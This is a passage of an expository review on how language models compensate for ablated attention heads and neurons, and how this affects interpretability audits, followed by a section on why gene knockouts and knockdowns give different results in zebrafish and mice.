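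Later measurements attribute a smaller share of self-repair to normalisation. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) ablated ten heads that copy the correct name in GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model. The rest of the network restored 0.97 of the lost margin. Of that 0.97, weaker copy suppression supplied 0.32 and the other heads and MLP layers supplied 0.51, which leaves about 0.14 for normalisation. In a task about true and false statements, Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the response to normalisation.

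Some of this disagreement probably arises because Rushing and Nanda tracked a single logit, whereas the two later studies tracked margins. Rescaling multiplies all logits by the same ratio, so its effect on a margin depends on the size of the margin. A ratio of 1.02 adds 0.2 to a logit of 10 but only 0.08 to a margin of 4.

### Repair by a few neurons

Rushing and Nanda also looked in the MLP layers for the neurons responsible for the reduction in erasure. In their example, a later component cancels 70% of what an earlier one adds to a logit, so removing the earlier one lowers the logit by only 30% of its direct effect.

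To see whether real neurons behave like this, they ablated a head just before the final MLP layer of Pythia-160M and identified the neuron that contributed most to repair on each token. On most tokens, this neuron lowered the correct logit in the intact model and lowered it less after the ablation. The MLP layer as a whole usually raised that logit, so measuring only whole layers would have hidden the neuron's opposing effect.

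A few neurons accounted for a large share of the self-repair. The final MLP layer of Llama-7B has 11,008 neurons, yet in over 40% of cases a single neuron compensated for at least 10% of the ablated head's direct effect. But different neurons compensate on different prompts. In the Pythia-160M experiment, no neuron was among the ten with the strongest self-repair on more than 16% of tokens. An auditor who found the compensating neurons on one set of prompts and froze them might miss the neurons that compensate on another set.

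These neurons are also only part of the mechanism. Rushing and Nanda estimate that about 40% of the neurons in the layer changed their contributions after an ablation, mostly by small amounts that cancelled out. Adding up only the largest repair contributions can therefore overstate the layer's net repair.

### Dropout and other explanations

Language models work surprisingly well after a head is removed, even though they never lose one in ordinary use. Wang and colleagues suggested that the cause was dropout, a training technique that sets randomly chosen activations to zero. A network trained this way can't depend too heavily on any single activation, and might learn backup components.

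Dropout can't be the whole explanation, because the Chinchilla model in the Hydra experiments and the Pythia models were trained without it and still show self-repair. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training might have a similar effect without dropout if weight updates occasionally break a component, which would favor networks that can withstand losing one. They did not test this idea.

Dropout might still make self-repair stronger. McDougall and colleagues found weaker copy suppression in Pythia than in GPT-2. This is only suggestive, since the models also differ in that GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed input tokens and score output tokens, while Pythia uses two. None of these studies tested the effect directly by training otherwise identical models with and without dropout and comparing their responses to ablation.

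Other evidence suggests that dropout may discourage layers from correcting each other. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what neighbouring layers write to the residual stream in undamaged models. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had just written. The exceptions were GPT-2 and Phi, and Patrawala and colleagues suggest that dropout in those models may be the reason. If dropout encouraged this type of correction, we would expect to see it most in those two families. But seven families are a small sample, and they differ in many other ways.

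The same study is relevant to an explanation that Rushing and Nanda call the iterative inference hypothesis. On this view, the residual stream holds a running estimate of the next token, and each layer updates it to reduce the remaining error. If one head copies a name, later heads that could also have copied it have no error left to correct. If that head is removed, the error is still present when the stream reaches the later heads, so they can correct it without being dedicated backups.

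The IOI heads fit this account quite well. On more general text, the backup heads sometimes copy names without any ablation. They also begin to copy names in the IOI task when given the version of the residual stream that the name movers read. Rushing and Nanda found other heads that respond to their own output. The more of one GPT-2 medium head's output they added back into its input, the less that head contributed.

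Patrawala and colleagues found a similar effect between layers. When they varied how much of one layer's output the next layer received, the next layer's opposition to that output rose and fell almost in proportion. When they removed the output completely, the next layer often wrote in the same direction as the missing output, most strongly early in the network. They note that removal on this scale puts the model in a state that never occurs in normal use, so the reversal could have a separate cause.

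The hypothesis doesn't cover every case. Rushing and Nanda report, from informal observation, that heads which track the previous token or continue a repeated sequence don't seem to be repaired. The heads that steer the name movers away from John also appear to belong to a fixed chain of steps, with no later head that can do the same job. Normalisation repair doesn't involve refining a guess at all. Rushing and Nanda had at first assumed that models repaired themselves on purpose, but the normalisation result made them more cautious. I think their caution is justified, because an ablation can put a network into a state that no input would produce, and some apparent repair may be a by-product of that.

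### How much an ablation can hide

Rushing and Nanda offer some reassurance to people who use ablation. A few components usually matter far more than the others, so they may still rank highest even if self-repair greatly lowers their scores. Someone who only wants to know which heads belong to a circuit doesn't need exact scores. If repair is usually incomplete and has no consistent pattern, perhaps an auditor can treat it as noise.

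Gupta and colleagues' measurements show when this is safe. They ablated the heads that copy the right name in six Pythia models, choosing the number of heads so that each model lost a similar direct contribution. They then repeated the ablation while holding the main backup and copy-suppression heads at their normal outputs, so that these heads could not respond to it. The table gives average results in logits on 2,000 IOI prompts.

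| Pythia model | Direct contribution removed | Fall in margin | Fall in margin with responding heads held |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.73 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | 0.82 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 0.46 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.77 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 1.02 |

In the three smallest models, the margin rose slightly after the ablation, so an auditor would have concluded that the heads supplying the answer were useless or mildly harmful. In the three largest, the network recovered between a third and a half of the lost margin, so the heads would still have looked important, but their scores would have been too low.

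Model size alone doesn't determine how much damage self-repair hides in an ablation. The smaller models had more copy suppression to release, about 1.1 logits at 410M against 0.2 at 12B, which explains part of the decline in self-repair with size. But individual heads still responded in the largest model, where holding them fixed increased the damage from 0.58 to 1.02. Gupta and colleagues suggest that responses in large models may be spread over more heads and partly cancel. These figures all come from one task with templated sentences. On factual recall, the 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model restored about 70% of the loss from ablating some layers.

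Variation in self-repair makes an auditor's job harder because it can change how heads rank. If the network restored the same fraction of every head's contribution, the ablation scores would be too small but in the right order. Suppose instead that one head contributes 1.0 and the network restores 80% of it, while another contributes 0.5 and the network restores 20%. Ablation gives them scores of 0.2 and 0.4, so the less important head ranks higher. Averaging over more prompts reduces random variation but can't correct this kind of difference between heads. Ablation scores are therefore reliable for heads that stand far above the rest, but much less reliable for borderline heads or for a claim that some head plays no part.

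Self-repair also occurs when heads keep running with altered weights. Gupta and colleagues used a deliberately crude method to round the weights of ten name-copying heads in Pythia-410M to 4-bit precision. The heads lost 1.70 logits of direct contribution, but the margin fell by only 0.54. An auditor who edits a head's weights instead of silencing it can therefore also underestimate the effect of the edit.

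## Is compensation switched on by removal or present all along?

The compensation that follows an ablation may come from an idle component that the removal recruited, or from an existing opposition that it released.

Partial removal can help separate these explanations, which complete removal can't do because it compares only two states. Suppose a main component contributes 1 to the logit margin, and an experimenter weakens its signal in steps. The table shows what three hypothetical later components would contribute at each step.

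| Signal left in the main component | 100% | 75% | 50% | 25% | 0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterweight | −0.4 | −0.3 | −0.2 | −0.1 | 0 |
| Backup with a threshold | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Graded backup | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

All three contributions rise by 0.4 between the intact model and complete removal, so a standard ablation would find the same compensation in each case. With partial removal, the counterweight's contribution rises in a straight line, while the contribution of the backup with a threshold stays flat and then jumps. The graded backup's contribution also rises in a straight line, even though it contributes nothing in the intact model. A straight line is therefore evidence against a sudden switch, but it doesn't show that opposition existed before the removal. To show that, the experimenter also needs to know what the compensating component contributes in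 the intact model.

### Removal as a dose

Ahmad and colleagues claim that self-repair is mostly the release of existing opposition. They tested this with prompts that ask whether a factual statement is true or false. They paired each true statement with a false one that differs only in the fact it asserts. The models were instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, and the main experiments used between 478 and 598 pairs that each model judged correctly.

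The units in this study are directions, the fixed vectors that neurons or parts of attention heads scale and add to the residual stream. In each model, giving one or two neurons the activations they had on the partner statement cut the margin for the right verdict by 53% to 57%. Ahmad and colleagues call these neurons the core.

They then varied the core's signal gradually. Let *a* be a core neuron's activation on the current statement and *a′* its activation on the partner. The midpoint is *m* = (*a* + *a′*)/2 and the contrast is Δ = *a′* − *a*. Setting the activation to any value *v* amounts to a dose of

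λ(*v*) = 2(*m* − *v*)/Δ

At λ = 1, the neuron has its normal activation. At λ = 0, its activation is at the midpoint, so it no longer distinguishes the two statements. At λ = −1, it has the partner's activation, so its signal is fully reversed.

Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 on a true statement and 1 on the false partner. On the true statement, *m* = 2 and Δ = −2, so zero ablation gives

λ = 2(2 − 0)/(−2) = −2

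This ablation reverses the signal at twice its normal strength instead of removing it. On the false statement, the contrast has the opposite sign, so the same ablation gives a dose of +2 and doubles the signal.

Mean ablation comes closer to removing the signal. If the neuron's average activation is 1.8, the dose on the true statement is −0.2. But a pair with activations of 2.1 and 1.9 has the same midpoint and a contrast of only −0.2, so the same average gives a dose of −2. In the true/false experiments, mean ablation produced doses as large as 5.1 in either direction. Ahmad and colleagues calculated the doses for two name movers in GPT-2 small and found that they fell outside the range from −1 to 1 in 40% of prompt pairs for one head and 8% for the other.

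In resample ablation, the dose depends on the donor prompt. A donor with an activation of 3 gives a dose of +1 on the true statement, which changes nothing, while a donor with an activation of 1 gives −1 and reverses the signal. Donors from unrelated text could give almost any dose. With all three methods, the activations determine the dose, and the experimenter doesn't control it.

Some of this variation cancels out. The doses of −2 and +2 in the zero-ablation example average to 0, so a balanced set of statements would give the right average if later components responded linearly at every dose. They don't respond linearly at large doses, and even if they did, results for individual prompts and averages over unbalanced sets would still be misleading.

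### The affine law

To measure a later direction's contribution, Ahmad and colleagues set the core to a chosen dose and replaced the direction's activation with its value on the partner statement, where the core had received the mirror-image dose. The contribution *E* is the resulting fall in the margin, and it is a total effect. The direction supports the right verdict at that dose if *E* is positive and opposes it if *E* is negative.

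Between the intact model and full reversal, they found that most contributions roughly follow

*E*(λ) = own + γλ

The slope γ measures how strongly the direction is coupled to the core, and "own" is the contribution that remains at a dose of 0. A direction is called a counterweight if its slope is negative and a relay if its slope is positive.

For example, one neuron in layer 38 of Gemma promotes the word "wrong". Averaged over true and false statements, its own term is about −0.22 and its slope about −0.73. On the fitted line, its contribution is −0.95 in the intact model, −0.22 when the core's signal is removed and +0.51 when that signal is fully reversed. Removing the signal raises the neuron's contribution by 0.73, which would count as compensation in an ablation study. But the contribution is still negative, so the neuron still works against the right verdict, though less strongly than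 before.

The own term reflects information that a direction gets by other routes. Ahmad and colleagues could calculate the core's share of the intact contribution for 47 directions, and the median was 39%. So even a strong counterweight usually responds to more than the core.

They had chosen 97 directions from the weights, without running any prompts, by looking for ones that promote or suppress words such as "true", "fake" and "wrong". The core could influence 81 of these. Sixty-eight had slopes reliably different from zero: 52 counterweights and 16 relays. Of the other 13, seven had slopes indistinguishable from zero and six narrowly missed the statistical cut-off.

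Ahmad and colleagues tested the lines by fitting them at doses of 1, 0 and −1 and then running new experiments at 0.5 and −0.5. The predictions were off by a median of 9% of each direction's range. They explained the least variance in Mistral, with an R² of 0.65, compared with about 0.9 in Llama and Qwen. These fits use one own term for true statements and another for false ones. With a single term for both, the predictions for Mistral were worse than guessing each direction's average.

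The weights also partly predicted which directions would respond. Ahmad and colleagues compared the vector the core writes with the vectors each later direction reads. Directions with better alignment tended to have larger slopes, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models. This suggests the coupling is a stable property of the network. It doesn't favour release over recruitment, though, because a backup that switches on when the core fails must also read the core's output. The alignment also doesn't show whether the slope is positive or negative.

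If the coupling is stable, the same directions should also respond to other disturbances. Ahmad and colleagues tested this with a perturbation trained to change the model's verdict. Fifteen of 31 directions came to support the right verdict under each of the three interventions, which were the swap, the perturbation, and both together. The agreement is only partial, but the perturbation acts on many layers at once, so we wouldn't expect it to reproduce the effects of changing one or two neurons.

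### How much the straight line settles

The held-out doses lie between the fitted ones, so predicting them is a fairly easy test. Joining the neighbouring measurements predicted them better than the straight line did, and a quadratic curve did better still. The curvature was small, and adding a quadratic term hardly changed the slopes. These results are good evidence against a large, sudden jump in the average response, but they don't show that the response is linear.

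Averaging may also hide switches. Each point on a line is a mean over hundreds of statements. If a backup switched on at a dose of 0.8 for some statements, 0.3 for others and −0.4 for the rest, its average contribution would rise gradually even though it switched on abruptly for each statement. Ruling this out would require measuring responses to individual statements at many doses.

The line also holds only over a limited range. Past full reversal, most responses level off, and only ten of the 68 directions stayed on their lines. Zero ablation can easily push a neuron past that point, as the example with activations of 3 and 1 showed.

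Results for models with two core neurons are mixed. A backup that switches on only when both neurons fail would respond more to reversing both together than the sum of its responses to reversing each alone. Mistral showed this pattern. In Gemma, the mean response to reversing both was 0.43, slightly below the sum of the separate responses, 0.34 and 0.13. Ahmad and colleagues explain the excess in Mistral as the signal that one core neuron still carries when only the other is reversed, which could occur without a backup that switches on.

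The label "counterweight" depends only on the slope, so the 52 counterweights include some directions that already support the right verdict in the intact model. For example, one attention direction in Mistral has an own term of 0.30 and a slope of −0.08, so it contributes about +0.22 to that verdict. It opposes the core's signal only in the sense that its support grows when that signal weakens.

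The study covered only a small part of each model, which is perhaps its most important limit. It used one true/false task, read the answer at a single token and selected directions whose effect on the vocabulary was easy to interpret. This selection could easily have missed backups that change where a later head attends or that write something other than truth words. The ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays applies only to the selected directions.

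### The name movers again

Ahmad and colleagues addressed part of this problem by testing the law on heads that other researchers had chosen. They returned to the task of naming Mary in GPT-2 small, used two of the three name movers as the core, and took the doses from pairs of prompts with the names swapped. Ten heads of interest lie in later layers, where the core can influence them. Seven of these followed the law, all with negative slopes. The copy-suppression head in layer 10 had the steepest slope, at −0.89, and the next steepest was −0.13.

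Of the remaining three heads, two are backup name movers whose slopes were too small to distinguish from zero. The third is the other negative head, whose contribution fell and then rose as the dose changed. Ahmad and colleagues traced this curve to the copy-suppression head, which influences the other negative head and was also responding to the dose. When they included the copy-suppression head in the core, the response became almost linear and R² rose from 0.41 to 0.97. The explanation is plausible, but they arrived at it only after seeing the exception.

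The count of seven also depends on the analysis. All ten heads qualified when Ahmad and colleagues measured contributions as they did in the true/false task. When they instead left the intact dose out of the fit, two of the later heads no longer qualified, but an earlier head that the core can't influence did. The strong opposition from the copy-suppression head is convincing, but the evidence is much weaker for the heads with small slopes.

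### Opposition between neighbouring layers

Patrawala and colleagues found corrections between neighbouring layers in five of seven model families, which is broader evidence of opposition in undamaged models. They measured the corrections with cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposites. In those five families, neighbouring layers averaged about −0.2, and some pairs went as low as −0.4. If both outputs have the same length, a value of −0.2 means that the second layer cancels a fifth of what the first one wrote. Layers further apart were mostly unrelated or reinforced each other.

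The cancellation is selective. Patrawala and colleagues approximated each layer's response with a linear function and examined its effect on the strongest parts of the previous layer's output. The next layer reversed some of these parts almost completely and strengthened others by about half. Layers that weren't correcting the previous layer's output left most such parts unchanged.

This pattern develops during pretraining. In OLMo 7B, whose training checkpoints are public, it was absent 5% of the way through training, had begun to appear by 21% and then grew stronger. Ahmad and colleagues found the same counterweights responding in the base versions of their models. An auditor who finds opposing components in a fine-tuned model therefore shouldn't assume that fine-tuning created them.

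However, these findings concern two different kinds of opposition. Patrawala and colleagues found cancellation mostly in the next layer and in the first two thirds of the network. The Gemma neuron that promotes "wrong" is five layers after one core neuron and ten after the other, close to the output. GPT-2 doesn't show the next-layer pattern at all, so that pattern can't explain the backup heads in GPT-2 small.

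Cancellation alone also can't explain why the next layer often writes in the same direction as a deleted output, because after the deletion there is nothing left to cancel. A linear response could produce this if the next layer also made its own contribution in that direction, which cancellation normally outweighed.

### Backups that respond to a particular loss

The backup name movers are the best evidence for recruitment. *Conditional Co-Ablation* identifies them by how much their importance grows when the three name movers are removed. This works far less well when other sets of heads are removed instead, even though removing them does similar damage. So the backups respond to the loss of particular heads rather than to damage in general.

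This is less of a problem for the release account than it may seem, since a head coupled to the name movers' signal would also respond mainly when that signal changed. The backups' contribution before the removal is more useful evidence. Together, they added 0.57 to the margin in the intact model and 1.68 after the name movers were removed. Their response also grew as the experimenters removed more name movers, while randomly chosen heads hardly responded.

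As a group, then, the backups already support the right name when the name movers are present, and they support it more when the name movers are missing. The affine law can describe this pattern with a positive own term and a negative slope. Some individual heads could still start at zero without this showing in the group total, and removing whole heads one after another is too coarse to rule out a threshold in any one of them.

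The size of the response is harder to reconcile with the law. Ahmad and colleagues measured slopes for seven backup heads, which add up to about −0.32. Removing the core's signal should therefore raise their combined contribution by about 0.32, but *Conditional Co-Ablation* reports a rise of 1.11. The larger figure comes from removing three name movers instead of adjusting two, covers eight backups instead of seven, and counts only direct effects. These differences may explain the gap, but some backups may also respond more sharply to a complete loss than the fitted lines suggest.

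Both accounts can be true of different heads in the same circuit. The copy-suppression head is a clear case of release, because it already opposes the right name in the intact model. The backup heads are closer to recruitment, although they increase support they already gave rather than starting from nothing. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't rule out a true switch, meaning a component that contributes nothing until another fails.

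### Consequences for an audit

Suppose a component directly adds 1.0 to the margin, but removing it lowers the margin by only 0.6. If a counterweight was already cancelling 0.4 of this, the component's net contribution in normal use was 0.6, so the ablation score is correct and the direct effect is an overestimate. If a backup switched on after the removal, the component had been contributing the full 1.0, and the ablation score is too low. An auditor who always raises ablation scores to account for self-repair would therefore exaggerate the importance of components that have counterweights.

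The two cases also require different searches. An auditor can find a counterweight that opposes the behaviour by removing it from the intact model and checking whether the behaviour becomes stronger. This test would miss a completely dormant backup unless the auditor removed the main component first. Fine-tuning could also change a behaviour by strengthening or weakening a counterweight without changing the components that promote the behaviour, and a search limited to those components would miss this.

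Auditors could adapt the dose method to fine-tuning by replacing a component's output with a mixture of the base and fine-tuned outputs, in steps from 0% to 100%. A sudden change in the effect would suggest a backup with a threshold, while a steady change would make one less likely. Auditors should measure the effect with the logit margin, because a count of misaligned answers can jump even if every component responds smoothly.

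## Why gene knockouts and knockdowns disagree

Geneticists find out what a gene does by disabling it and looking for what goes wrong. They can disable it permanently by changing the DNA, or temporarily by reducing what the gene produces. The two methods often give different results for the same gene. In many reported cases, the permanent loss does less harm, even though it is usually more complete.

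### Two ways to silence a gene

A typical gene is a stretch of DNA with the instructions for a protein. The cell copies the gene into a messenger molecule called mRNA, which ribosomes read to build the protein. Animals generally carry two copies of each gene, one from each parent.

A knockout disables the gene in the DNA itself. Researchers cut the gene at a chosen point with an engineered enzyme, such as CRISPR-Cas9 or a TALEN, and the cell often loses or gains a few letters of DNA when it repairs the cut. Ribosomes read the gene's message three letters at a time, so the effect depends heavily on exactly how many letters are lost. *Genetic compensation induced by deleterious mutations but not gene knockdowns* (Rossi, Kontarakis and colleagues, 2015) describes two mutations in *egfl7*, a zebrafish gene involved in building blood vessels. One mutation deleted three letters and removed just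 one of the protein's 277 amino acids. The other deleted four, which shifted the reading of everything that followed and produced 29 wrong amino acids and then a premature stop signal. The resulting fragment was 77 amino acids long, and the researchers detected very little of it when they tried to produce it in human cells.

A knockdown reduces a gene's product without changing its DNA sequence. Salanga and Salanga (2021), in *Genotype to Phenotype*, describe several methods that use short molecules designed to pair with the gene's messenger RNA (mRNA). Some antisense molecules cause an enzyme to cut the mRNA. Morpholinos, which are synthetic antisense molecules, instead block the ribosome or disrupt the processing that turns the initial RNA copy of the gene into finished mRNA. RNA interference uses small RNAs to make the cell destroy the mRNA or stop translating it into protein.

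Zebrafish researchers have used morpholinos widely because they are quick and cheap. Researchers inject morpholinos into embryos of one to four cells. The embryo slowly breaks them down, so they are useful only for studying embryos, as *Advances in the Study of Heart Development and Disease Using Zebrafish* explains. Researchers call the treated fish morphants to distinguish them from mutants. CRISPR interference, a newer knockdown method, uses a disabled form of Cas9 that binds to the DNA without cutting it and prevents the cell from copying the gene into RNA.

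### Defects that disappeared in mutants

The disagreement became hard to ignore once gene editing made zebrafish mutants easy to produce. In *Reverse genetic screening reveals poor correlation between morpholino-induced and mutant phenotypes* (2015), Kok, Shin and colleagues mutated more than 20 genes and found that only a small proportion of the mutations caused defects in the embryo. For ten genes, the mutants lacked defects that earlier studies had reported in morphants. According to Salanga and Salanga, morpholino studies had linked six of these ten genes to the growth of vessels between the body segments, but all six mutants had normal vessels.

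Kok and colleagues then compared published morphant defects with the results of the Sanger Institute's large zebrafish mutation project. About 80% of the defects did not appear in the mutants. The mutants could have escaped these defects if they still had some working protein, either because the mutation hadn't fully disabled the gene or because the mother had supplied working messenger RNA in the egg. Kok and colleagues thought both explanations unlikely, and recommended treating mutants as the standard for deciding what a gene does.

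If side effects of the morpholinos caused the defects, injected mutants that lacked the target gene should have developed them too. Rossi and colleagues tested this with *egfl7*. Morphants had severe blood vessel defects, but mutants with the four-letter deletion looked normal and grew into fertile adults, apart from brain haemorrhages in fewer than 5% of them. The researchers crossed fish that had one normal and one mutant copy of the gene, injected the offspring with the morpholino, and genotyped 32 embryos that developed defects. Seventeen had two normal copies, 12 had one of each, and 3 had two mutant copies, whereas the usual rules of inheritance predict about 8, 16 and 8.

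Embryos with two mutant copies were much less sensitive to the morpholino than their siblings. At half the dose, only one of 42 affected embryos had two mutant copies, when about ten would be expected. Of ten injected embryos that looked normal, eight did.

This result is evidence against general toxicity, which would have harmed mutants and normal embryos alike. It also makes it unlikely that the mutants stayed healthy because they still produced some working Egfl7, since the morpholino should have reduced that supply and caused defects. More plausibly, the mutants had adapted to the loss of the protein.

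The results are harder to interpret at higher doses. Rossi and colleagues found that 2 or 4 nanograms of the morpholino activated *p53*, a gene that can trigger cell death and whose activation is a common sign of morpholino toxicity. The 1-nanogram dose did not activate *p53*, but judging by the three affected mutants, it may still have had some unwanted effects.

Incomplete knockdown doesn't explain the disagreement either. The 1-nanogram dose left morphants with about 20% of the normal amount of protein. The remaining protein could make a knockdown look too mild, but the knockdown here was much more harmful than the knockout. Rossi and colleagues also tried CRISPR interference, which reduced the message by about 60% and again caused blood vessel defects. A control version that bound the opposite DNA strand did not.

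Rossi and colleagues measured more than 6,000 proteins to find out what protected the mutants. Only one, Emilin3a, differed significantly between mutants and normal embryos. It shares an important section with Egfl7 and was more than five times as abundant in the mutants. Messenger RNA from three *emilin* genes was also more abundant in mutants, but not in morphants or after CRISPR interference. Injecting *emilin* messenger RNA into morphants restored normal circulation in a significant proportion of them. Emilins can therefore make up for at least part of the loss of Egfl7, though the researchers expect other genes to help too.

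Other genes show the same pattern. *Genetic compensation* (El-Brolosy and Stainier, 2017) reviews an earlier experiment on *Azi1*, a mouse gene that helps form cilia, the tiny hairs on a cell's surface. RNA interference against *Azi1* reduced the number of cilia in normal cells but not in mutant cells, which had formed cilia normally. *tmem33 is essential for VEGF-mediated endothelial calcium oscillations and angiogenesis* (Savage, Kurusamy and colleagues, 2019) reports that zebrafish with a mutation in *tmem33* developed normally and were partly protected against a morpholino for that gene. CRISPR interference caused defects similar to those in fish given the morpholino, and adding normal *tmem33* mRNA reversed them.

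### The damaged message as a trigger

Compensation can occur because losing a protein makes related genes more active. For example, the mouse protein RPL22 normally limits the activity of a related gene, *Rpl22l1*, so mice without RPL22 produce more of the related protein. But this compensation should also follow a knockdown, which removes protein too. El-Brolosy and Stainier cite HDAC-1 and HDAC-2 as an example, since knocking out or knocking down either one raises the level of the other. Protein loss alone therefore can't easily explain why the *emilin* genes became more active only in mutants.

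El-Brolosy, Kontarakis and colleagues (2019), in *Genetic compensation triggered by mutant mRNA degradation*, studied what triggers compensation in mutants of six zebrafish genes and four mouse genes. In each case, at least one related gene had become more active. When the researchers restored the normal mRNA in several of these mutants, the related genes stayed just as active, which indicates that the missing protein was not the trigger.

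A change in the DNA wasn't enough either. Some mutants showed no response, including two whose mutations created a premature stop signal but whose faulty messages remained at normal or nearly normal levels. Cells usually destroy such messages through nonsense-mediated decay. When the researchers disabled *upf1*, a gene essential to this process, in three of the mutants that did respond, more of the faulty message survived and the related genes were no longer more active.

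Injecting normal zebrafish embryos with RNA that lacked its usual protective cap also triggered the response. Cells quickly break down uncapped RNA. Embryos injected with uncapped *vegfaa* RNA made more of the related *vegfab* message, even though their own *vegfaa* gene was intact. RNA with an added sequence that resisted breakdown had no such effect.

Perhaps the most informative control was a mutant that made no message. The researchers deleted either the entire gene or its promoter, the stretch of DNA where copying begins, so the fish had neither the protein nor a faulty message to destroy. The related genes did not become more active when the deleted gene was *hbegfa*, *vegfaa* or *alcama*. Zebrafish without any *egfl7* gene had pronounced blood vessel defects, unlike those missing only four letters of it. However, the *emilin* genes still became somewhat more active in the fish without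 any *egfl7*, so the decay of the message may not be the only trigger.

This response, called transcriptional adaptation, seems to depend on sequence similarity. In three mouse cell models, at least half of the genes whose sequences resembled the faulty message became more active, compared with at most 21% of other genes. Genes with similar sequences often produce similar proteins, which would explain why the response can be useful. But a gene with a similar sequence may not be able to do the missing gene's job, so increased activity alone doesn't show that it compensates.

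### Disagreement over the mechanism

Ma and colleagues reached a partly different conclusion in 2019. According to Salanga and Salanga, Ma and colleagues studied *capn3a*, a zebrafish gene whose morphants have small livers. The mutants had normal livers and higher activity in ten related genes. *Induction of a transcriptional adaptation response by RNA destabilization events* (Xie, Jakutis and colleagues, 2025) explains the resulting dispute between two models. In Ma and colleagues' model, a protein called Upf3a binds to the faulty message while it is still intact and brings enzymes to the related genes, making those genes more active. The premature stop signal matters in this model, but the message doesn't have to decay. In the rival model, fragments of the decaying message enter the nucleus and activate the related genes.

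Xie and colleagues, whose group had proposed the decay model, tested whether RNA decay could activate related genes without a premature stop signal. They used Cas13d, an enzyme that cuts RNA instead of DNA, to destroy the messenger RNA of the mouse gene *Actg1*. Within 14 hours, the related gene *Actg2* had become more active, although the amount of ACTG1 protein had not noticeably changed. They found similar increases in genes related to two other targets. They also inserted a self-cutting RNA sequence into *Actg1*, which led to the strongest *Actg2* response they had seen. These results support the decay model for *Actg1*, but they don't rule out a role for Upf3a in other genes.

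They also show that a knockdown can trigger adaptation if it works by destroying the mRNA. Adaptation may therefore depend on whether an intervention destroys the mRNA, not on whether it is permanent. A morpholino that blocks the ribosome can leave the mRNA intact, and CRISPR interference prevents the cell from making it. RNA interference fits this explanation less well because it often destroys the mRNA, yet the *Azi1* experiment found defects after RNA interference that were missing in mutants. Destroying mRNA for a short time may not always produce enough compensation to prevent defects.

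More recent work has identified a possible link between mRNA decay outside the nucleus and gene activity inside it. In *Mechanisms linking cytoplasmic decay of translation-defective mRNA to transcriptional adaptation*, El-Brolosy, Oak and colleagues (2026) disabled genes across the genome in mouse cells with a faulty *Actg1* gene to find those whose loss weakened the *Actg2* response. The strongest candidate among RNA-binding proteins was ILF3, which moves between the nucleus and the rest of the cell. Removing it reduced *Actg2* activity in the mutant cells but not in normal ones. The faulty mRNA still decayed without ILF3, so ILF3 probably acts after decay has begun.

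### How often adaptation occurs

The same study gives some idea of how common transcriptional adaptation might be. The researchers compared two ways of disabling each of 84 genes in a human leukaemia cell line. Cutting the DNA should produce faulty messenger RNA and trigger adaptation, while CRISPR interference should reduce the protein without triggering it. They looked for other genes whose activity after cutting was at least 1.5 times both its normal level and its level after CRISPR interference. They found 754 pairs of a disabled gene and a possible adapting gene, or about nine pairs per disabled gene. The number varied considerably, with 21 for *DDX21* and two for *CSNK1E*.

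These pairs are only candidates, because another 2,559 pairs showed the opposite pattern, with a larger increase after CRISPR interference. A difference between the two methods is therefore weak evidence of adaptation by itself. But El-Brolosy and colleagues (2026) checked five candidates individually and confirmed all of them. In each case, the increase disappeared when they disabled either *UPF1*, the human version of *upf1*, or *ILF3*. The screen measured gene activity, not whether the extra activity kept cells healthy, so it can't be used to estimate what fraction of disagreements between knockouts and knockdowns is due to adaptation.

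Adaptation can also depend on the stage of development. In *Fine-Tuning Amyloid Precursor Protein Expression through Nonsense-Mediated mRNA Decay*, Rahmati, Chebli and colleagues (2024) found adaptation in the *APP* gene family in zebrafish embryos and in human cells at an early stage of becoming neurons, but not in more mature human cells or adult zebrafish brains. The response may also take time to have an effect. Salanga and Salanga describe zebrafish with a mutation in *nid1a* that had shortened bodies for the first three days but recovered by the fifth, whereas morphants, in which the gene was knocked down, stayed short.

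Some evidence for compensation doesn't involve knockdowns. Researchers can delete a gene from an animal's first cell onward, or delete it later and only in certain cells. El-Brolosy and Stainier describe several mouse genes for which the later deletion had worse effects. For example, deleting the tumour suppressor gene *Rb1* in resting cells allowed them to start dividing again, but resting cells from mice that had always lacked the gene didn't restart, at least partly because they had more of a related protein, p107. Morpholino toxicity can't explain this difference, since both groups lost the gene through a change in their DNA. In some other cases, the difference might arise because deleting a gene throughout the body also affects surrounding tissues.

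### When the knockdown is wrong

When a knockdown disagrees with a knockout, the cause may be a misleading knockdown rather than compensation in the knockout. Morpholinos can affect genes other than their target, and Salanga and Salanga note that they can activate *p53* and genes involved in immune defence and cell stress. Even careful controls can miss these problems. In *The Serine-Threonine Protein Kinase PAK4 Is Dispensable in Zebrafish*, Law and Sargent (2014) disabled *pak4* and got normal, fertile fish, contradicting their own earlier morpholino experiments. Those experiments had passed RNA rescue, a standard test in which researchers add the targeted gene's messenger RNA and check whether the defects disappear. Law and Sargent still concluded that the defects in the morpholino-treated fish had been misleading.

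A knockout can also be misleading, because the mutant may keep some of the gene's function. Cunningham, Bellipanni and colleagues (2020), in *Deletion of morpholino binding sites (DeMOBS) to assess specificity of morphant phenotypes*, note that a cell may get around a mutation by processing the gene's messenger RNA differently or by starting the protein at a later point. Salanga and Salanga describe a possible case in *pxr*, a zebrafish gene involved in responding to foreign chemicals. Two mutants with large deletions in the gene still responded to a chemical that acts through *pxr*, suggesting that they still made a working protein.

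Cunningham and colleagues developed a direct test of the morpholino. They make a small change to the DNA that encodes the morpholino's binding site, in a part of the gene's message that comes before the instructions for the protein. The change should have little effect on the gene, but it stops the morpholino from binding properly. Any defects that remain after injection must therefore come from the morpholino's effects on something else. The table shows how this test and the test on mutants can separate the main explanations when a mutant looks normal but a morphant does not. It applies only if the morpholino can still bind to the mutant's message.

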